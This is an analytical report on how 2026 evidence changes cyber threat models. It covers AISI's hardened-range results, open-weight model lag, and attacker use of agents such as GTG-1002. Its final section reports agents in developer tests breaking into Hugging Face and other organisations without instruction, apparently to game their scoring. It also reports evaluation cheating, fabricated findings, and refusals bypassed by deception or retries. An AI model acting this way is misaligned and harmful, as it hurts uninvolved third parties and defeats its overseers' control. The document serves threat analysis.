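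The Last Ones was an easy target in one respect, because AISI had planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much harder test. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so AISI didn't know in advance how a model could succeed.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that they received only this objective. They formed hypotheses,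 designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs.

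A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of about 75%, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

### How much the caveats take away

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions that the public can use. The range had automated protection but no security team, and no AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to obtain one credential, and didn't have to steal data or disrupt the company.

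The largest flaw was an error in the router's configuration, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described them as effectively starting from a position of assumed compromise. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but provides very little evidence about whether they could get in. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test the two starting positions separately.

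The models had no internet access or human guidance, which probably made the task harder. AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could take over whenever an agent got stuck.

It's less clear how the network compares with real ones. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services. It has no real users to deceive and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in a large company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. But he added that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise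 any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The most important caveat seems to be that the test had no security team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, defenders would have had 15 hours to notice something wrong. That might well be enough time for a company that monitors its network at night to stop the attack, but probably not for one that waits until Monday morning to check its alerts.

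Evaluators also need to examine how a model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score alone can give the wrong impression of a model's skill.

### Which assumptions fail

| Assumption in an older cyber threat model | Standing after the 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| A skilled person has to direct each stage of an attack | Failed inside simulated networks |
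| An agent can only follow a route that somebody has planted or described | Failed on Zero Energy |
| A long attack costs more than most criminals could pay | Failed for the cost of running the model |
| A novice's own skill sets the limit | Failed on puzzles, and doubtful for unpatched systems |
| An attacker first has to get into the network | Still holds, and Zero Energy did not test it |
| A capable security team can detect and stop an intruder | Untested against these models |
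| A developer's safeguards restrict what attackers can use | Holds only while attackers depend on hosted models |
| Attackers want money, secrets or disruption | Still holds |

The last assumption, about what attackers want, is easy to overlook because it has hardly changed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports an NCSC finding that fits this description: recent attacks with AI tools exploited weaknesses that weren't new.

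Some defences, such as intrusion detection, therefore matter more than before. If a threat model relies on attackers lacking the skill to move through a network, defenders should assume attackers now have that skill and check whether anyone would notice the intrusion. This takes effort, but much less than redesigning the whole threat model.

Sceptics can also cite Booz Allen's tests, in which all nine frontier models scored zero on an unseen flaw in a large production library but almost perfectly on a planted one. This is a good reason to distrust tests with planted flaws, including AISI's earlier ranges. It is weaker evidence of a general limit, because it concerns a single flaw and Zero Energy had no planted route.

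### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to cyberattacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Both levels require adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development.

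In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber security, again as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was "Critical". It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all of the model's uses as an agent. On 1 September, about seven months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold.

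Outside testers partly support this classification. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack workflows | 27% | 59% |

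Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Astra improved sharply in every category except the top one, where neither model solved any challenges. That result is evidence against interpreting "Critical" as the ability to break into any system.

Zero Energy came closer to OpenAI's alternative condition, which involves new strategies and only a general goal. According to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI considered the behaviour it observed there to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a range can be hardened without anyone defending it. But OpenAI had to decide in September, three months before AISI published these results. Waiting for them would have meant developing the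 model for longer without the required protections.

### The open-weight lag as an expiry date

OpenAI's monitoring works only because Astra runs on computers that the company controls or can see into. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, an attacker can use that instead. A threat model that relies on a developer monitoring its users will then be out of date, and AISI has published the most useful estimate of when that will happen.

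AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with closed models released earlier. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 narrow cyber tasks. On cyber ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was four to seven months behind, depending on the test. In internal evaluations of models from most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

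The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI gives the range results less weight, since it has few ranges and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long task.

A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the pace of improvement. If horizons double every 4.7 months, open models would be between 0.9 and 1.5 doublings behind, which means they could handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. (This combines two measurements made with different tasks, so it's only a rough guide.)

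Safeguards added little further delay. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The open models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, arrived within weeks. It completed The Last Ones in a joint British and American test, according to TechInformed. Its attempts reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive cyber work.

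How far Kimi K3, an open-weight model, lags depends on the measure. On average, it completed close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, managed in AISI's April test. But measured by finishing the range at least once, it was less than four months behind Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to do so. The shorter lag should matter more to defenders, because an attacker who can easily repeat an attempt needs only one success.

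OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If an open-weight model of similar cyber ability follows four to seven months later, it will arrive between January and April 2027. Help Net Security reports that Haigh of the NCSC used a lag of four to six months and expected such models to become available during 2027.

The estimated lag could be too long or too short. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. But it warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. A leading open-weight developer could also decide to keep its next model closed.

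A company whose threat model assumes that attackers can only use hosted models should write down when it expects that to change, and review the assumption before then. For a model like Astra, January 2027 is the prudent date. After that, the company's plan should still work if an attacker has a similar model on a private computer.

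## Attacks seen in the wild and the cyber threat model

Tests on simulated networks show what an agent can do when an evaluator tells it to attack, but not whether criminals and spies use agents this way or how well it works for them. Most of the evidence about real attacks comes from threat intelligence that AI and security companies publish about attackers they have caught.

In the usual cyber threat model of 2023 and 2024, AI only assisted human attackers. A language model might help with code, or write and translate phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious software. Skilled people still broke into the network and decided what to do there. Microsoft's "Medium" threshold, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), similarly covers a model that helps a low-skilled attacker with phishing and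 planning, but not with carrying out the attack.

Early threat reports matched this picture. Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* in January 2025. Ten months later, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the group described the earlier pattern as attackers using AI for "productivity gains".

The old model also implied a limit on scale. If every intrusion needs skilled people, a group can attack only as many organisations as its staff can handle, however good its phishing emails are.

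### The extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the first well-documented challenge to this model, in which one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

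Claude Code searched targets for weaknesses, collected login details and broke into networks. It also chose which data to steal, analysed victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the demands. Under the old threat model, only people did these tasks.

The same report describes a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic concluded that this person couldn't have built essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. That is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and an observed attack has no control group to test it against.

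### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a larger case, an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if a handful means about five.

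The operators built a framework in which Claude broke an attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances of itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at three main points:

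- approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it
- authorising the use of stolen login details to reach further systems
- deciding which data to take and keep

Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check of how the work was divided between Claude and people. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, then writing and using an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in both examples. This fits Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort, once choosing targets and setting up the campaign are included.

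But a share of the work is a poor measure of control. In their few minutes of work, the humans made the decisions to break in and to steal.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

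### The dispute over Anthropic's account

The published report on GTG-1002 names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or file signatures that other defenders could look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the campaign or recalculate the 80–90% estimate, which Anthropic based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since describing Claude doing the work of a hacking team advertises Claude's abilities, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. Its later work has drawn similar complaints, including from a social media user quoted in The National (2026) who dismissed the company's September 2026 findings as claims that "cannot be verified".

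It is also unclear how new the campaign was. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools. Anthropic argued that several operations per second proved the attack was autonomous, but ordinary scanning software can work that fast, so the speed shows only that a machine was sending the requests and not that it was deciding what to do next.

Anthropic had answers to some of this criticism. It notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, and there are good reasons not to name victims of espionage in public. It acknowledged that the tools were ordinary but argued that the framework combined them in a new way. The report also includes details that would not help to promote the company, such as the fabricated findings and the small number of successes.

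Anthropic's later data support the claim that GTG-1002 was unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, as the old threat model would predict. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued attack techniques, no more than some accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk. It stood out because its AI agent linked many stages of an attack.

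The same study found that the share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and used a scoring system that Anthropic designed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that by September 2026 GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The report covers the most notable cases, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. It answers one earlier criticism by including indicators for several groups and linking two findings to work by others, but the claims about GTG-1002 itself remain as hard to check as before.

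### Google's reports, January 2025 to November 2026

The best outside test comes from Google, which has reported on attackers' use of AI repeatedly since January 2025. Its reports draw on misuse of its Gemini models, its tracking of known groups, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business.

| Report | Main finding |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Attackers gain productivity |
| November 2025 | Attackers use malware that calls on AI to change its behaviour while running |
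| February 2026 | Attackers are beginning to show interest in building agents |
| May 2026 | A criminal group has an exploit for an unknown flaw, probably developed with AI |
| September 2026 | Agents run a large credential theft in under six hours, but Google has seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline |
| November 2026 | A system turns newly released patches into attacks with no person involved |

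The apparently steady progress towards autonomy in this sequence partly reflects what Google could see. In February 2026, Google reported that attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a state group, GTG-1002, using them against about 30 organisations. The group used Claude, so Google was unlikely to notice it unless a victim hired Mandiant.

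The May finding concerned a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had the chance to fix. Google expressed high confidence in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that criminals had used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit. It inferred this partly from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A more careful attacker could have removed both. The exploit bypassed a second login check but still required a valid password.

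In the credential theft reported in September, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of login details from others. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the AI managed the scanning, fixed problems and switched internet addresses on its own. Google still didn't consider this a fully autonomous pipeline.

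Ten weeks later, Google announced that it had found one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that analysts discovered a system called exploit_agent, labelled a "pilot" in a comment in its settings, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held stolen data but also other attack tools, so it isn't clear how much exploit_agent had achieved.

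Google subtitled the November report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and promoted its own AI defence product in a companion post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Its detailed findings are more cautious than either title. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months, or between February and May 2027. So far, attackers have mostly used agents to exploit simple flaws. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, told the Hindustan Times that attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

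The FBI provided some confirmation from outside the AI companies. On 13 November 2026 it warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for testing security, since at least August. Their targets included organisations in finance, government, defence and healthcare.

The cases become easier to compare when each task is listed separately, instead of placing them on a single scale of autonomy.

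| Case | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Directed the operation | Carried out many steps, chose data to steal, set ransoms |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chose targets, approved each escalation, checked findings | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Credential theft, 2026 | Wrote the instructions | Scanned, solved problems and avoided blocking |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Built the system and supplied access to models | Went from patch to attack unaided |

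In August 2025, Anthropic emphasised that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in the extortion campaign. Three months later, when contrasting that campaign with GTG-1002, it said people were "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be accurate, because someone can direct an operation while leaving important choices to software. But they show how easily a company can make the same case sound more or less autonomous.

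Google's reports support Anthropic's broader claim that agents were starting to carry out attacks, but they can't confirm the details of GTG-1002 or that it was the first attack of its kind.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Anthropic can see only what attackers do with Claude. Google sees a wider range of activity through Mandiant, but only after an organisation has noticed a problem and asked for help, or an attacker has made a mistake, as with the exposed server. Exploit_agent could also use models running on local computers, where no AI company would see its activity.

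Noisy attacks are also easier to detect. Google found that open-source attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces. This may be true of the frameworks in general, or mainly of the attackers who got caught.

An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened. If attackers carry out five autonomous attacks, and observers have an independent 10% chance of detecting each one, the observers will miss all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In September, Google accurately said that it had "not yet observed" a fully autonomous pipeline. A threat modeller who concluded from this that none existed would have had to reverse that conclusion within ten weeks, and may have been wrong even in September.

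Reported totals have a similar problem, because they rise when attackers become more active, when investigators get better at spotting AI, and when companies publish more often. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist said it was now safe to assume that every threat actor used AI in some way. This is a sensible assumption for planning, but not a measurement of how many attackers use AI.

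### Labour no longer sets the same limit

The clearest change to the threat model is that the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of targets as it once did. In GTG-1002's first worked example, a person spent about two minutes reviewing an hour of Claude's work, or ten minutes reviewing four hours. If reviewing were the only task, one operator could supervise 24 to 30 such jobs at once. The real number would be lower, because the operators also had to catch fabricated results.

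Later cases support the same conclusion. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates, had targeted about 50 organisations. Some of the group's research continued while its members were away. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, reusing one successful method with small changes. Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did almost all of that work.

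These numbers don't form a trend, because some count targets and others count victims or stolen tokens. They also don't quite support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. A lone political activist, whom Anthropic cites as another example, had built a custom scanning tool. AI seems to have let a few capable people do the work of a larger team, which is a serious change but different from turning a novice into an expert.

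Anyone revising a threat model should therefore treat skill as less of a limit on the scale of attacks and look for what now slows attackers down. Judging by these cases, the obstacles include checking the AI's findings, obtaining the first valid password and getting reliable access to a good AI model.

### From patch to exploit

Defenders used to count on some time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on organisations that hadn't installed it. A patch reveals where the flaw was, but someone had to study the change and write an exploit. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that, according to Google, language models are good at this because the attacker can give them a small set of material, such as the old and new code and the release notes, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

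IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations that began four days after two flaws in print-management software became known. The attackers were probably using a language model.

Four days is too short for many maintenance schedules. If an organisation installs patches once every 30 days and a patch can appear on any day of the cycle, the organisation will still be exposed after four days in 26 cases out of 30, or 87%. With weekly patching, the figure is three in seven, or 43%. (One fast campaign doesn't establish a new average, and some attackers raced to exploit patches before they had AI.)

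Google's broader figures suggest the pace has increased. Disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose only slightly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes a measurable part of the change in pace to AI. The August figure could be an outlier, and a rise in disclosures may mean researchers are finding flaws before criminals do.

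AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of fake or broken exploits appeared online. Defenders had to check them while looking for real attacks. Enough failed exploits can use up the time defenders need for working ones, which an older threat model might miss if it counts a failed exploit as harmless.

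### Stolen models and hijacked tools

AI companies can ban attackers, check customers' identities and charge for use. In September 2026, Google still considered the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Criminals increasingly avoid this cost by stealing other people's access.

Mandiant investigated several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used their AI allowances. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell this access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator. The political activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that give software access to a model.

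A stolen key also makes the attacker look like a legitimate customer. Banning that account cuts off the victim, and the attacker can move on to another key. Requests made with a stolen key still pass through the developer's systems, where classifiers can examine their content. A threat model for a hosted AI system should therefore rely less on knowing who the customer is and more on detecting what the system is doing.

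Attackers now target AI products themselves. As of February 2026, Google (2026) had not observed advanced state groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. By May, criminals were attacking AI software to get into wider networks. The criminal who targeted 30 AI companies tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model. In November, the Hindustan Times reported that suspected North Korean hackers had altered Claude Code's settings on victims' computers so that starting the program downloaded malware.

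The November case lets an attacker exploit an innocent user's agent, as planted instructions do. It isn't an attack on the model itself, so it doesn't directly contradict Google's February statement.

### The balance between attack and defence

In February 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers keep updating their cyber threat models using threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. It said the updates should cover new kinds of attack, how attackers actually use AI, and changes in the balance between attackers and defenders.

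A capability threshold can depend on how quickly defenders work. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that can automatically find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". If defenders become faster, the same model could fall back below the threshold, so a developer using such a definition has to measure defenders' progress as well as the model's.

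The Forum found that company thresholds mostly cover help for people with little expertise and attacks that AI can carry out from start to finish. Companies generally have no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-resourced groups. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms, but acknowledges that they could cause great harm.

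Later cases make this gap harder to justify. GTG-1002 was a state-sponsored group, and people approved its main steps, so it fits neither scenario well. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that had automated much of its work and was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders had relied on attackers having to spend time and money responding to each new detection, but this group no longer had to spend much of either.

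The same models also help defenders, although the published results are less detailed. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. They took ten days to map the full operation, banning accounts as they found them. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws in software and another, CodeMender, to fix them. In May 2026 Google reported that it may have prevented a mass attack by discovering the criminals' zero-day, which it disclosed to the software's maker. It didn't specify whether AI had helped with that discovery.

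Finding more flaws helps defenders only if organisations install the fixes. Each patch protects those who install it, but it also gives a system like exploit_agent something new to analyse. Faster discovery may therefore help companies that patch within days while leaving slower organisations more exposed to attack.

Other defences can give companies more time where patching is slow. Sally Vincent, an engineer at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity can expose an attacker who has a valid password. This should work particularly well against the current frameworks, which generate a lot of traffic. Google expects them to become quieter, so a company that relies on detecting heavy traffic should retest that defence as new versions appear.

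## Unauthorised actions by AI agents during developers' own tests

Every attack that Anthropic and Google traced to criminals and spies involved someone who meant to do harm. Cyber threat models generally assumed such an attacker, using an AI model that its developer had already released. In a statement on cyber resilience, OpenAI described threat modelling as identifying "how AI capabilities could be weaponized", which implies a person with a target in mind.

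In 2026 several companies disclosed that agents in their own tests had broken into real organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. By August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), behaviour seen in testing was "forcing labs to rethink some safety assumptions".

### The 2026 cases

In the best-documented case, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, during an internal OpenAI cyber security evaluation. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased system. About 700 agents took part. They ran with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full cyber abilities, and they were not instructed to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance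 of frontier AI, part II*. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. The independent organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations in August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

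According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint includes an earlier case in which OpenAI models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

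Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The evidence comes from Anthropic's own reporting, which followed a public disclosure by OpenAI.

Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The article doesn't mention a case at Google, although OpenAI's claim about "every major AI lab" would include Google.

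The UK's AISI found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. AISI doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to play down such behaviour.

### The agent as threat actor

| Part of the threat model | Misuse by a person | What the 2026 cases add |
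|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone using the model | The agent itself |
| Motive | Money, secrets or disruption | Completing a task or scoring well |
| Place | A product in public use | A test, or other work inside the company |
| Victim | A target the attacker chose | A third party with no part in the test, or the developer |
| Contribution of AI | Uplift to the attacker | The whole attack |

"Motive" here means the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent wants anything. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they attacked because of the test, not out of hostility towards Hugging Face.

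Less serious cases show the same pattern. In October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite it. In April 2026, a group of agents that was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files had trouble sharing files with one another, and one of them put the files on the public internet. The Indian Express reports both cases, which OpenAI disclosed in September along with four others.

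If the agent is the actor, uplift is no longer a useful measure, because there is no attacker whose chances with and without AI an evaluator could compare. Evaluators need to know what the agent can do and how often it goes beyond what people have authorised. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a year and one in 100,000 leads to an attempted break-in. That would be ten attempts a year, without anyone deciding to attack. (These figures are invented.)

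Under the new threat model, an agent may act on its own, so a cyber test with reduced safeguards is one of the most dangerous things a developer can do with it. Reducing safeguards so that trusted staff can measure a model's abilities would be safe if malicious users were the only danger.

By September, OpenAI's published threat model included this possibility. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that a highly capable model could cause severe cyber harm either through a malicious person's use or by taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI applied the second case to internal development as well as released products. Google DeepMind had already extended some safety reviews to large internal deployments in 2025.

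### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework already included safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models used heavily inside the company. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber security. Critics, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, claimed that this rating required the safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

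Five months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the agents clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

The attack can't settle the original dispute, because it involved newer models. GPT-5.3-Codex may well have lacked long-range autonomy in February. But the attack exposes a weakness in OpenAI's condition. The 2025 framework listed long-range autonomy as a research category and set no threshold for it, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge when the safeguards should begin.

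OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber security without definitive proof, but it didn't make the same cautious assumption about long-range autonomy, the other half of the condition. Doing so would have been consistent, though more expensive.

A second dispute was over whether the Hugging Face models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnson thought a plain reading of the framework suggested they had. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" at least one of them had. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly when Nolan asked in July.

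The wording leaves room for disagreement. One route to "Critical" requires exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnson acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. In September OpenAI described Astra, which had no part in the attack, as its first "Critical" model, which implies that it did not think the earlier models had reached that level. Later tests give that judgement some support for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never reached the goal in AISI's hardened network, but they don't cover the stronger unreleased model.

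### OpenAI's promise to rewrite its framework

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together in the framework, and to take better account of future models' abilities and the environments they operate in.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's statement that the changes were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. This is credible, since the company was also responding to early evidence about Astra. The two developments call for different revisions. Astra's abilities fitted an existing threshold, whereas the attack showed that OpenAI needed to pay more attention in its framework to what can go wrong during a test.

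As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI has published several related documents, but none of them replaces it:

- The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company meets legal requirements. It lists "loss of control" as a risk, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.
- September's disclosure framework covers how the company reports misaligned behaviour.
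- The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October, sets out how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.
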